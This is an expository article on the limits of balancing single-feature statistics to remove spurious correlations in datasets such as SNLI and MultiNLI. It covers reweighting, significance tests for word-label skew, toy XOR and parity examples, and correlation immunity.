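# Limits of balancing single-feature statistics to remove spurious correlations

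## Label-correlated features and the ways of balancing a dataset

In machine learning, a correlation between a property of the inputs and the correct answer is spurious if a model should not rely on it. Datasets for training and testing language and vision models contain many such correlations, often because of how people collected the data. A common remedy is to balance the dataset by changing its composition, or the weight of each example, until the property no longer predicts the answer.

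In supervised training, each example pairs an input with a label, the answer the model is supposed to give. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce its errors on these examples, without access to the reasons the labels are correct. The model can therefore learn any regularity that reduces those errors, including accidental ones from data collection.

The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, or SNLI, shows how such accidents happen. Each input is a pair of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and the label states whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015, *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*) collected the data by showing crowd workers the caption of a photograph, without the photograph, and asking for three new captions: one definitely true, one that might be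 true and one definitely false. For a caption about two dogs running through a field, the instructions gave the examples "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch".

People who have to write many false captions look for quick ways to do it, and one is to say that nobody is in the picture. *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* (Serrano, Dodge and Smith, 2023) reports that 2,368 examples in the SNLI training set contain the word "nobody" and are labeled contradiction, while only 13 examples with the word have another label.

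Here, a feature is any property that one can compute from an input, such as whether it contains the word "nobody". The simplest features are yes/no functions, where f(x) = 1 if the example x contains the word and 0 if it does not. The important statistic for a feature is the distribution of labels among the examples that have it. Of the 2,381 examples that contain "nobody", 2,368 (99.5%) are contradictions, compared with about a third of the whole dataset. Nothing in the task justifies this gap, since "Nobody is in the room" follows from "The room is empty".

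"Nobody" occurs in only about four of every thousand training examples, so by itself it can do little for a model's score. But many other features also correlate with the label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found that "sleeping" and "cat" also point to contradiction, that "outdoors" and "animal" point to entailment, and that long hypotheses tend to be neutral. To measure the total effect, they used a partial-input probe, a model that receives only part of the input. Their probe was a simple text classifier given the hypothesis without the premise. The label describes a relation between the two sentences, so the classifier should have had to guess. It classified 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most frequent label.

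A rule such as "if the hypothesis contains a negation, answer contradiction" is a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions, such as real-world use.

A correlation in the data, such as the one for "nobody", does not prove that a particular model uses it; that takes a separate test. In MultiNLI, a later inference dataset with more varied text, the odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" is present, but a model trained on the dataset may not use the word. To test for such use, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, had a language model edit each example to remove the feature while keeping the relation between the sentences the same, then measured how far the classifier's prediction moved. Of ten features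 that correlated with a label, nine influenced the language model BERT and six influenced its successor RoBERTa. In sentiment classification, they found no correlated feature that the model exploited.

Replacing crowd workers with language models does not remove label-correlated features. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave three language models nearly the same instructions that the SNLI workers had received. Classifiers that saw only the resulting hypotheses reached 86% to 96% accuracy, compared with 72% for the same kind of classifier on the human-written ones. GPT-4 often contradicted captions with the phrase "swimming in a pool", which occurs more than 10,000 times in the training examples it generated. Label-correlated surface features also occur outside sentence-pair datasets. Ravuru and Srivastava found them in RewardBench2, a dataset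 of preferences between model answers.

### Three conditions that go by the name of balance

Researchers use "balanced" for at least three different properties of a dataset, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

Often "balanced" means only that the classes are equal in size, which does not constrain what any feature predicts. SNLI is balanced in this sense by construction, since every worker wrote one sentence per label. MultiNLI's classes are also nearly equal, with 68,656 contradictions, 68,897 entailments and 68,622 neutral pairs in the version analysed in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021). Yet 76.1% of the pairs whose second sentence contains "no", "never", "nobody" or "nothing" are contradictions, compared with 30.0% of the other pairs.

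Single-feature balance is a much stronger requirement. For every feature on some list, such as every word in the vocabulary, the labels of the examples with that feature must be distributed uniformly, or at least as they are in the whole dataset. The best-known form of this requirement comes from *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021), which defines a competency problem as a task in which no single feature carries any information about the label.

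The two versions, "uniform" and "equal to the overall distribution", agree when the classes are equal in size but can differ badly otherwise. In CivilComments, a dataset of online comments, 11.3% of the training comments are toxic. A word that appeared in as many toxic comments as harmless ones would satisfy the uniform version but would still be strong evidence of toxicity, because its presence would raise the probability that a comment is toxic from 11.3% to 50%.

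The third condition concerns a known attribute that someone has identified in advance as a likely source of trouble, such as the background of an animal photograph or the sex of a job applicant. Here balance means that the label Y and the attribute Z are statistically independent, so that P(Y, Z) = P(Y) × P(Z). Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, call the operation that achieves this joint balancing, and define it as multiplying the probability of every example by P(Y)P(Z) / P(Y, Z). They point out that making the classes equal in size, or the attribute's values equally common, does not produce independence.

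A yes/no feature is independent of the label exactly when examples with the feature have the same label distribution as the whole dataset. If contradictions make up a third of the pairs with a negation word and a third of all pairs, they must also make up a third of the remaining pairs. In practice, joint balancing deals with one or a few attributes that somebody has chosen and annotated, while single-feature balance tries to cover thousands of features that nobody has looked at individually.

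The word "group" can also mislead, because papers define it differently. For Schrouff and colleagues, balancing groups means making the values of Z equally common. For Idrissi and colleagues, a group is a combination of class and attribute, such as entailment with a negation word. Making all of those combinations the same size guarantees that class and attribute are independent, which balancing Z alone does not.

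### Four operations on ten job applicants

*Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2011) uses a dataset of ten job applicants, five men and five women. The employer accepted four of the men and two of the women, so the acceptance rates are 80% and 40%, and sex predicts the outcome. Four operations can remove this correlation. The rows below for resampling and reweighting follow the paper's formulas, and the rows for adding and filtering apply the same goal to its data.

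| Operation | Women accepted | Women rejected | Men accepted | Men rejected | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original data) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | women 2/5, men 4/5 |
| Adding examples | 2 + 2 = 4 | 3 | 4 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 4/7 for both |
| Filtering examples out | 2 | 3 − 2 = 1 | 4 − 2 = 2 | 1 | 2/3 for both |
| Resampling | 5 × 6/10 = 3 | 5 × 4/10 = 2 | 5 × 6/10 = 3 | 5 × 4/10 = 2 | 3/5 for both |
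| Reweighting | 2 × 1.5 = 3 | 3 × 0.67 = 2 | 4 × 0.75 = 3 | 1 × 2 = 2 | 3/5 for both |

Adding examples means finding or writing new ones, here two accepted women and two rejected men. Only this operation of the four brings in new information, and it is usually the most expensive. VQA v2, a dataset of questions about images, is an example of this method. It pairs each question with a second image that changes the answer.

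Filtering takes less effort but discards information. A strict version cuts every combination of label and attribute down to the size of the smallest, which would leave four of the ten applicants. The same rule applied to MultiNLI would keep six groups of 1,521 pairs, about 4% of the data. Filtering can also overshoot. Gururangan and colleagues warn that removing every contradiction containing "no" would leave the word mostly in neutral and entailed pairs, making it a clue to those labels instead. Similarly, removing all four accepted men from the ten applicants would leave one man, who was rejected, so being male would predict rejection. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) also counts adversarial filtering as this kind of balancing. In adversarial filtering, a model picks out the examples that are too easy to predict.

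Resampling keeps the dataset at its original size. It draws examples from each combination of feature value and label, with repetition where necessary, until the combination is as large as it would be if the feature and label were independent. Women are half of the applicants and 60% of all applicants are accepted, so independence would give three accepted women, while the data have two.

Reweighting reaches the same proportions without adding or removing examples. Each example's weight is the expected share of its combination divided by the observed share. For accepted women, the weight is (0.5 × 0.6) / 0.2 = 1.5, so an error on one of these examples counts one and a half times during training. This is joint balancing as Schrouff and colleagues define it, with the same ratio. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, note that sampling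 the rarer class more often and weighting it more heavily are equivalent in expectation, though the results of a finite training run may differ.

Giving the one rejected man a weight of 2 makes him count twice, but it doesn't add a second rejected man with a different education or one seeking a different job. This may seem minor with ten applicants, but it matters for "nobody" in SNLI. To give all three labels equal total weight, the 13 examples that aren't contradictions would need, on average, about 364 times the weight of a contradiction, which would also amplify any peculiarities of those 13 sentences. Filtering would do no better, because it could keep at most 18 of the 2,381 examples.

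### Training sets and test sets

People balance datasets for two purposes, and a method can achieve one without achieving the other. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between training failures, in which biased training data keep a model from generalising, and evaluation failures, in which the test set contains patterns that a model can exploit.

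A training set should be judged by the model it produces, particularly by how that model behaves where the old correlation no longer holds. Average accuracy can hide failures in those cases. Entailed pairs with a negation word make up 0.7% of the MultiNLI training data, so on a test set of the same composition a model could get every one of them wrong and lose less than a percentage point of accuracy. Researchers therefore often report worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the combination of label and attribute where the model does worst. By this standard, an imbalance is harmless if the trained model ignores it, and balancing has failed if the model still goes wrong. Kamiran and Calders accordingly altered only the training data in their experiments and left the test data unchanged.

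A high score on a test set should be evidence of the intended ability, a property psychologists call construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only 53.4% of the articles offered evidence for it. One of its recommendations is to measure the phenomenon and nothing else. CV-Bench, a test of visual understanding, does not always do this. Some of its questions ask which of two objects is closer to the camera, and Brown and colleagues report that when books are one of the two, they are the right answer in 60 of 64 cases. A model that has learned this pattern can answer most of these questions correctly without the image. In a test set, such an imbalance is a defect even if no current model exploits it, because it leaves a second explanation for a good score.

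The needs of evaluation and training can conflict. An inference example that a hypothesis-only classifier gets right is a poor test item, but it may still be worth training on. Gururangan and colleagues observe that the easy examples include real inferences, such as the one from "dog" to "animal". Gardner and colleagues write that data without single-feature correlations are needed "both to evaluate systems and (presumably) to train them". The "presumably" is fair, because the need for such data in evaluation follows fairly directly from the purpose of a test, but only experiments can show whether training on them helps.

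Either way, balancing acts only on the features chosen for it. After reweighting, sex no longer predicts the outcome for the ten applicants, but position still does, since all four who applied for board positions were accepted and all three who applied in education were rejected. Ethnicity predicts the outcome better than before, with the weighted acceptance rate rising from 83% to 89% for native applicants and falling from 25% to 18% for non-native applicants.

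A designer could lengthen the list of balanced features by collecting more applicants and balancing ethnicity and job type too. Serrano and colleagues put 3,866 words on their list for SNLI. If every feature one can list is balanced, what can a model still learn from the data besides the task?

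## The proposal that no single word should predict the label

Gardner and colleagues argue for balancing every word on the grounds that understanding a sentence requires combining many pieces of meaning, each of which reveals little about the whole. The word "amazing" appears in praise, but also in "not exactly amazing", in "amazing that anyone paid for this", and in sarcasm. A competent speaker would not judge a film review by that one word. A dataset for testing such competence should therefore make the word uninformative, so that a model has to use the rest of the sentence to get the label right.

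In a competency problem with yes/no features x₁, …, x_d and a label y of 0 or 1, p(y = 1 | x_i = 1) is 0.5 for every i. With three labels, each has a probability of one third given any single feature. All the information about the label lies in combinations of features, and every correlation between a single word and the label counts as spurious.

The proposal is easy to accept for inference, where the word "cat" alone shouldn't determine whether one sentence follows from another. It is harder to accept for sentiment, because reviews containing "amazing" really are more often positive. Gardner and colleagues grant this, and agree that someone who only wants to sort film reviews accurately should use the correlation. But they argue that it reflects how often reviewers choose the word when they liked the film, and that learning this frequency doesn't show that a model understands how people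 express opinions. Whether the condition is appropriate therefore depends on what the dataset is for. The condition is also very strict, and Jacob Eisenstein has objected that natural language almost never meets it.

### How a mild preference skews a word

Gardner and colleagues model the reason real datasets violate the condition as rejection sampling. Suppose half of the examples with "amazing" in an unbiased source are positive. Someone building a dataset draws an example from this source. If it contains "amazing" and is negative, they discard it with probability r and draw again. They add any example they don't discard to the dataset.

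Take 200 draws that contain the word. The 100 positive ones all stay, and so do 100 × (1 − r) of the negative ones. The share of positives among the examples kept is therefore

p(y = 1 | x_i = 1) = 100 / (100 + 100(1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r).

The share is 0.5 when r = 0, 0.526 when r = 0.1, and 1 when r = 1, however common the word is. With three labels, if both of the other labels are rejected at rate r, the share is 1 / (3 − 2r). The 99.5% share of contradictions for "nobody" in SNLI then corresponds to a rejection probability of about 0.997.

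Gardner and colleagues intend the model only to approximate the result of crowd workers' habits, not to describe their psychology. It can reproduce any skew toward a label, because each share between 0.5 and 1 corresponds to some value of r. This makes the model convenient for calculation but weak as an explanation.

Collecting more data in the same way does not help. If n examples contain the word, and each is positive with probability p = 1 / (2 − r), the observed share has mean p and variance

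p(1 − p) / n = (1 − r) / ((2 − r)² n).

Gardner and colleagues' formula for the variance of the observed share squares the factor (1 − r) / (2 − r)², which looks like a mistake. At r = 0 it gives 1/(16n), but the variance of the share of heads in n fair coin tosses is 1/(4n). Their test is unaffected because it does not use this formula. As n grows, the variance goes to zero and the observed share approaches 1 / (2 − r) instead of 0.5.

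The paper's abstract states that realistic datasets "increasingly deviate" from competency problems as they grow. This means that more words have a skew distinguishable from chance, and presumably that a model can learn the skew of more words, though the skew of any given word stays the same size.

Adding annotators can weaken spurious correlations more than adding data. If annotators' preferences are unrelated, one person's tendency to use "amazing" in positive examples may offset another's tendency to use it in negative ones. But annotators also share instructions, source texts and social biases, and the preferences that result don't cancel out. To weaken these shared preferences, Gardner and colleagues suggest prompting annotators with images instead of text, or giving them randomly chosen words to include.

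### A significance test for every word

The model leads to a simple test. For each word and label, let p̂ be the observed share of the label among the word's n occurrences, and p₀ the share under uniformity. Then

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

is the number of standard errors by which the label is over-represented. SNLI has about 28,000 distinct words, so testing each at the 1% level would flag around 280 of them by chance alone. Gardner and colleagues therefore divide 0.01 by 28,000, a standard precaution called the Bonferroni correction. The threshold then lies at about z = 4.96.

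If the makers of a two-label dataset reject negative examples containing "amazing" one time in ten, the expected share of positive labels among the remaining examples with that word is 0.526, which is 0.0263 above an even split. The standard error is 0.5/√n, where n is the number of occurrences, so z is about 0.0526 × √n. It reaches the threshold of 4.96 at roughly 8,900 occurrences, but the test then has only an even chance of detecting the bias, because the observed share is as likely to fall below its expected value as above it. A 90% chance takes about 14,000 occurrences. The table gives the smallest share that passes the threshold for words of different frequency.

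| Occurrences of the word | Two labels (uniform: 50%) | Three labels (uniform: 33.3%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 74.8% | 56.7% |
| 1,000 | 57.8% | 40.7% |
| 10,000 | 52.5% | 35.7% |
| 100,000 | 50.8% | 34.1% |

Earlier work, including that of Gururangan and colleagues, ranked words by pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of p̂(y | x_i) / p̂(y). When the classes are equal in size, the denominator is the same for every word, so this ranks words by the share alone. A word that occurs five times, always in contradictions, then ranks above "nobody", even though its z is only 3.2, compared with about 68 for "nobody". Researchers have to set an arbitrary minimum frequency to exclude such words. A word with 100,000 occurrences and a 37% share would have a z of about 25 but would rank low by mutual information whatever the minimum frequency.

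SNLI contains many words of this last kind. The two with the highest z for the neutral label are "for" and "to", perhaps because adding a purpose is an easy way to write a caption that might be true. The word with the highest z for entailment is "there". Proebsting and Poliak looked for words with a high share instead. They did not find "There" to be a give-away word in SNLI, but it was one in the entailed hypotheses they generated with language models.

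The test overstates the evidence for words that often repeat within an example, because Gardner and colleagues count each repeat as a separate occurrence although they all share a label. A more basic problem is that z depends on both the size of a skew and the amount of data, so a word with a 33.5% share would fail the test in a large enough dataset. Two later methods weigh frequency differently. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) ranks pairs of adjacent words by mutual information weighted by the logarithm of frequency, which favours common words much less than the √n in z does. One of its top pairs is "nobody is", which occurs only in contradictions. Ravuru and Srivastava keep a significance test but also require a minimum odds ratio, so a tiny skew does not qualify however often the feature occurs. The association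 must then also hold in data they had set aside.

Gardner and colleagues also applied the test to a problem in grammar. In "We ate spaghetti with forks", the phrase "with forks" belongs to the verb, while in "We ate spaghetti with meatballs", "with meatballs" belongs to the noun. They took each combination of verb and preposition as a feature and found that many combinations predict the attachment, but they do not count some of these correlations as artifacts. For example, a phrase with "of" after "have" almost always belongs to the noun, since the alternative is archaic English. A statistical test cannot distinguish a rule of the language from an accident of data collection, so someone who knows English has to decide. The blanket condition was meant to make that kind of judgement unnecessary.

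### Do models use the mildly skewed words?

Gardner and colleagues tested two language models, ALBERT trained on SNLI and RoBERTa trained on RTE, a much smaller inference dataset. They assigned each word that occurred at least 20 times to the label for which its z was highest, then picked the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest for each label. They gave each model these words one at a time, once as the premise with an empty hypothesis and once as the hypothesis with an empty premise, and averaged the probability that the model assigned to the label.

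For SNLI, the probability was higher for the high-z words by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. For RTE, they report only entailment, where the difference was 2.2 points. They attribute the smaller effect to RTE having about a hundredth as much data as SNLI.

They acknowledge that a model may treat a word differently in context. They used inputs that no reader would ever encounter, because swapping skewed words for unskewed ones in real sentences would mostly have produced nonsense. The words with the highest z for contradiction also very probably include "nobody" and "no", which earlier methods had already found. An average over 50 words does not show how much of the gap comes from words like "for" and "to".

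Ravuru and Srivastava's edits to whole sentences avoid the first difficulty. They also ran a simpler check on unedited data. They took examples that contain a feature but whose correct label is not the one associated with it, and checked whether the model wrongly predicted the associated label more often than it did on examples without the feature. In these tests, RoBERTa was unaffected by features associated with contradiction that BERT relied on.

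### Editing examples to remove the skew

If a dataset already has skewed words, its makers can ask people to change existing examples slightly and label the results afresh. Gardner and colleagues worked out when the edited examples will be balanced. Take the edited texts that contain a certain word, let q be the share of them whose original label was positive, and let s be the edit sensitivity, the probability that the edit changed the label. If label changes are independent of everything else, the new share of positives is q(1 − s) + (1 − q)s, which means that

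new share − ½ = (q − ½)(1 − 2s).

The skew disappears if q was already ½ or if s = ½. In the model, q is ½ only if the original data were unbiased, which leaves nothing to repair, or if the word was never in the original text and the editor always added it. For the second condition to hold for every word, each edited text would have to share no words with its original, which would make it a new text rather than an edit. The practical advice is therefore to flip the label in about half of the edits, so that s is close to ½.

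The independence assumptions are very strong, and Gardner and colleagues say that no human editing of language can satisfy them. Someone turning a negative review into a positive one adds "amazing" to make it positive, so the choice of word depends on the new label. They treat the result as a guideline and recommend flipping about half the labels, keeping the flips unrelated to which words change, and monitoring the statistics as the data come in.

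Two sets of existing edits fit the guideline. BoolQ consists of yes/no questions about a paragraph, and the median sensitivity across words in its edited questions is 0.429. By the formula, a word with that value should keep about a seventh of its skew. Many words in the original questions leaned toward "yes", but almost none in the edited questions deviated significantly. Part of the original lean may reflect "yes" being the more common answer overall, which would lead the test to flag many words because it compares each one with 50%.

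Editors of the IMDb film reviews changed the label every time, so the sensitivity is 1.00 for every word. The artifact statistics of the original and edited reviews showed no apparent difference. This matches the formula, since 1 − 2s = −1 leaves a skew at full size and reverses its direction. But the calculation applies to the edited reviews alone. Pooling them with the originals cancels the two skews for any word that survives every edit, because that word then appears equally often with both labels.

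Gardner and colleagues see a further benefit in edits. A random sample from a large space of possible texts will almost never include two that differ in a single feature, so it gives little evidence about which small changes alter the label. A model that favours simple rules may learn a rule under which few small changes alter the label. Pairing an original with its edited version provides some of the missing evidence.

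### Datasets filtered or checked with the test

Selecting examples can also reduce the skew, even when the selection ignores words. Dataset Cartography (Swayamdipta et al., 2020) sorts training examples by how a model's confidence in the correct label changes during training. An example is "ambiguous" if that confidence fluctuates. Gardner and colleagues took the ambiguous examples from SNLI, balanced their labels, and compared them with a random sample of the same size, because a smaller dataset has fewer words with a statistically significant skew anyway. The ambiguous examples had far fewer skewed words, including both common words with a mild skew and words with an extreme one.

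Swayamdipta and colleagues showed that models trained on ambiguous examples generalise better, and Gardner and colleagues take the two findings as support for the competency condition. The support is indirect because ambiguous examples are also harder and differ from other examples in many ways besides their word counts.

*Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (Wu, Gardner and colleagues, 2022) filters on z directly as it builds a dataset in batches. Before each batch, the method computes z for every feature in the data accepted so far and lists the features with the highest values for each label. It then rejects any new example that has a feature listed for its label. The features include single words, pairs of adjacent words, the length of the hypothesis, its word overlap with the premise, and the predictions of a hypothesis-only model.

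When Wu and colleagues trained a language model on SNLI and had it generate new examples, their filter rejected about 85% of them. They then retrained the generator to avoid the skewed features and combined its filtered output with filtered SNLI. Training BERT on the result raised its accuracy from 80.3% to 82.8% on SNLI-hard, the part of the test set that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong, but lowered it from 90.5% to 88.1% on the full test set. On HANS, a test set where word overlap is misleading, the same procedure applied to MultiNLI raised accuracy from 54.4% to 67.7%. Larger models usually gained less, and ALBERT's largest version gained nothing on one of the two hard MultiNLI sets. The new SNLI training set also had about 928,000 examples, compared with 549,000 in the original, so better balance may not account for all of the improvement.

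Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2025) used the same filter in *FinNLI*, on sentence pairs about company finances. A language model had written the hypotheses, and it often used "may" in neutral ones, so the word had a z of 94.7. Filtering brought the highest z for any feature down to 35.2, for high word overlap between premise and hypothesis. That is still about seven times the threshold for SNLI, and Magomere and colleagues acknowledge that models can exploit the remaining correlations.

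In their results, the filter removed so many neutral examples with "might" that the word became a clue to contradiction instead. They describe this as an improvement because the word's z fell from 56.8 to 25.8, but their listing assigns the first value to neutral and the second to contradiction. Gururangan and colleagues had warned of the same overshoot for "no".

Writing examples from templates gives much tighter control over how words correlate with labels. Sugimoto, Onoe and Yanaka (2023) built *JAMP*, a Japanese dataset on reasoning about time, by filling templates with names, verbs, dates and durations. They tested for correlations while generating the data, and changed the vocabulary and templates wherever a word was skewed towards a label. All but one word in the training set fell below the significance line, and the exception was just above it. In an English dataset on the same subject,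 many words correlate with the labels. However, filling *JAMP*'s templates at random also produced unnatural sentences, such as "Charlie sucked ink", and Sugimoto and colleagues threw out about 40% of the test sentences by hand.

### What counts as a single feature

Gardner and colleagues call the choice of which features to balance "admittedly somewhat arbitrary". They consider words an uncontroversial place to start and say that one might also want to control for more complex features. Their grammar example already treats a verb and a preposition as one feature, and Schwartz and Stanovsky later considered extending the requirement to pairs of words in general. Gardner and colleagues do not claim that balancing words removes all shortcuts. They also do not want to balance every combination of words, because they think the combinations carry the meaning that a model is supposed to learn.

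One of the JAMP templates shows that the result of the test depends on which features are counted. Its premise has the form "Ellen achieved her goal within six years" and its hypothesis the form "Ellen achieved her goal within five years". The label is entailment if the first number is no larger than the second, and neutral otherwise. Suppose both numbers are drawn at random from one to nine, in the same unit, and the two labels are then made equally common. Every number then occurs exactly as often with entailment as with neutral, counted the way Gardner and colleagues count words, so all nine pass the test. Yet the label is neutral in ten out of eleven cases when the premise contains a nine, and always entailment when the hypothesis contains one. "The premise contains a nine" is as simple a feature as "the example contains a nine", and a model that reads the two sentences separately can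 use it without comparing any numbers.

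## How individually uninformative features predict the label together

The numbers in the JAMP template pass the word test because the label depends on how two of them compare. Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that balancing words generally leaves combinations like this in the data, and that balancing the combinations too will eventually leave nothing for a model to learn. They base the argument on two toy datasets, one of which supports a weaker conclusion than they draw from it.

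### From single words to whole texts

Gardner and colleagues distrust single words as evidence for a label because context, such as negation or sarcasm, can reverse their meaning. Schwartz and Stanovsky point out that context can reverse longer phrases too. Adding "not" before "very good" turns praise into criticism, and "worst day ever" may be meant as a joke. If this is a reason to balance single words, it is also a reason to balance pairs and triples of words.

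Balancing single words does not balance pairs of words, so combinations of each length need separate balancing. Added context can also reverse the meaning of a combination of any length, so balancing has to continue until the combinations are as long as the longest text in the dataset, at which point the texts themselves no longer predict their labels.

The step from words to pairs is the most open to dispute. Gardner and colleagues stop at words because they think combinations carry the meaning. Schwartz and Stanovsky write that if a model misses sarcasm, its entire reasoning process "can be considered spurious". By that standard, a cue is spurious if it ever fails. Anything short of the full context sometimes fails, so the standard nearly guarantees the conclusion that everything needs balancing. A standard based on how often a cue fails could stop earlier, since presumably fewer contexts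 reverse "worst day ever" than reverse "worst".

### Four phrases

The first toy dataset is a training set for sentiment with four phrases.

| Phrase | Label |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Each of the four words occurs twice, once with each label, so the set has perfect single-feature balance. Each pair occurs once and determines the label. A model can therefore get every training example right either by learning what the words mean or by memorising the four pairs.

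Schwartz and Stanovsky use two test phrases to distinguish a model that has memorised word pairs from one that has not. Given "not very good", the memorising model matches "very good" and wrongly predicts positive. Given "good", it has no memorised pair to match and has to guess. When Serrano and colleagues balanced individual words in SNLI, word pairs became more imbalanced.

The paper does not mention that the four phrases fit English no better than they fit a language in which "good" means bad, "bad" means good, "very" negates and "not" intensifies. In that language, "very good" is still positive and "not good" is still negative, but both test phrases have the opposite label from English. Without prior knowledge, a model that has learned a consistent grammar from these data therefore has an even chance of getting both test phrases wrong. Adding a single example, "good" with a positive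 label, would rule out the second language, but it would also unbalance the word "good".

### The XOR table and its asterisk

The other toy dataset is meant to show that balancing can go too far. It uses the function XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1. The four phrases also follow XOR if "not", "bad" and a negative label each count as 1. Schwartz and Stanovsky list the four possible inputs, then add four more examples so that every pair of bits occurs once with each label.

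| Original input | Label | Added input | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 | 0 | * 0 0 | 1 |
| 0 1 | 1 | * 0 1 | 0 |
| 1 0 | 1 | * 1 0 | 0 |
| 1 1 | 0 | * 1 1 | 1 |

They conclude that no model could learn anything from the enlarged dataset. This depends on what the asterisk means, which they do not explain. If it only marks the added rows for the reader, each input appears with both labels and the conclusion holds. But if the asterisk is a token in the model's input, the label is still fully determined, because it is the XOR of the two bits when the asterisk is absent and the opposite when it is present.

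If we count the asterisk as a third bit, the label is the parity of the three bits, which is 1 when the number of ones is odd. Every bit and every pair of bits is balanced, but all three together determine the label.

For text, it is more natural to treat the asterisk as visible. To balance "very good", people would write a longer negative example, such as "not very good", rather than label the identical phrase negative, and the added word would serve as the asterisk. Schwartz and Stanovsky exclude this case in a footnote, where they assume that balancing is the last step in building a dataset and that nobody can add longer examples afterwards. That assumption suits datasets whose makers filter at the end, but not those whose makers balance by writing new examples.

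Balancing word combinations of every length, up to that of the longest texts, does remove all signal. Suppose the longest texts have n words, and treat a text as the set of its words. Only the text itself contains all n of its words, so balancing that combination means the text must occur equally often with every label. A combination of n − 1 words occurs in the text made of just those words and in some longer texts. The longer texts are already balanced across labels, so the shorter text must be too. The same reasoning applies to each shorter length, down to one word. Filtering could achieve this balance only by deleting everything, unless the data already contained identical texts with conflicting labels.

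Even this result depends on which features are included. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same words, so balancing every set of words in a dataset can still leave the label predictable from word order.

### A majority vote that beats balanced pairs

A model can exploit parity without computing it, by using a simpler rule. Suppose three features x₁, x₂ and x₃ are each either +1 or −1, and the label is y = −x₁x₂x₃. If all eight inputs are equally common, each feature and each pair of features is balanced across the two labels. The table compares the label with a majority vote of the three features.

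| x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Label y | Majority vote | Vote correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | no |
| +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | yes |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | yes |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | yes |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | yes |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | yes |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | yes |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | no |

The majority vote is right in six cases out of eight, although x₁ alone is right in only four. If the dataset is meant for training or testing models on parity, the vote is a shortcut with 75% accuracy, and balancing all the pairs does not remove it. The effect weakens slowly as features are added. With eleven features and y equal to minus their product, every combination of up to ten features is balanced, and a majority vote is still right 62% of the time.

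However, ordinary training of a linear classifier would not find this rule. Suppose the classifier multiplies the sum of the three features by a weight w and uses the size of the result as its confidence. The sum is 1 or −1 in the six cases it gets right and 3 or −3 in the two it gets wrong, so it is three times as confident in its errors. Its total confidence is then the same for the six correct cases as for the two errors, and under the usual training losses, which penalize confident errors heavily, the best value of w is zero.

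More generally, Quirke and Belrose (2025) prove in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* that if the average of every product of up to N features is the same in each class, no polynomial of degree N in the features achieves a lower expected loss than a constant prediction, provided that the loss is convex. The loss functions normally used for linear classifiers are convex, but the error rate is not, so the vote can be 75% accurate even though it can't help such a classifier achieve a lower expected loss than a constant prediction. A neural network with a hidden unit that computes the vote can achieve a lower loss, because it can treat the vote as a single feature and give it moderate confidence.

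### Correlation immunity

Cryptographers call a function correlation immune if small groups of its inputs reveal nothing about its output. Thomas Siegenthaler introduced the term in 1984 because he wanted ciphers whose output would not reveal their parts. *Perfect Combinatorial Structures in Coding Theory and Cryptography* (Potapov, 2026) defines a function of n inputs as correlation immune of order k if fixing any k inputs, at any values, leaves every output as frequent as it is overall. An adversary who learns k of the inputs therefore learns nothing about the output. Similarly, a partial-input probe that sees any k of the features can predict the label no better than one that sees none.

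When all inputs are equally common, immunity of order 1 is the same as single-feature balance measured against the overall label distribution. The balance must hold whether a word is present or absent. The label −x₁x₂x₃ is immune of order 2, and the parity of n bits is immune of order n − 1. Only a constant function is immune of order n, which is Schwartz and Stanovsky's point about full-length balancing.

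Any function of inputs that are +1 or −1 can be written as a polynomial, a sum of products of those inputs, each with a coefficient. A yes/no label is immune of order k exactly when its polynomial contains no product of between one and k inputs. The majority vote of three features is ½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃), which has single-feature terms, so it is not immune at all. Because its last term has a coefficient of ½, the vote has a correlation of ½ with the label −x₁x₂x₃ and predicts it with 75% accuracy.

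High immunity restricts how a label can depend on its inputs. Any yes/no label is an XOR of terms, each an AND of some inputs, and the label's degree is the length of the longest AND. Siegenthaler proved that, for n inputs, the degree plus the order of immunity is at most n. A label that requires all n conditions to hold has degree n, so it cannot have even first-order immunity. Entailment partly works this way, since a hypothesis with several claims follows only if each claim does. If all combinations of true and false claims were equally common, no choice of wording could stop a single false claim from predicting the label.

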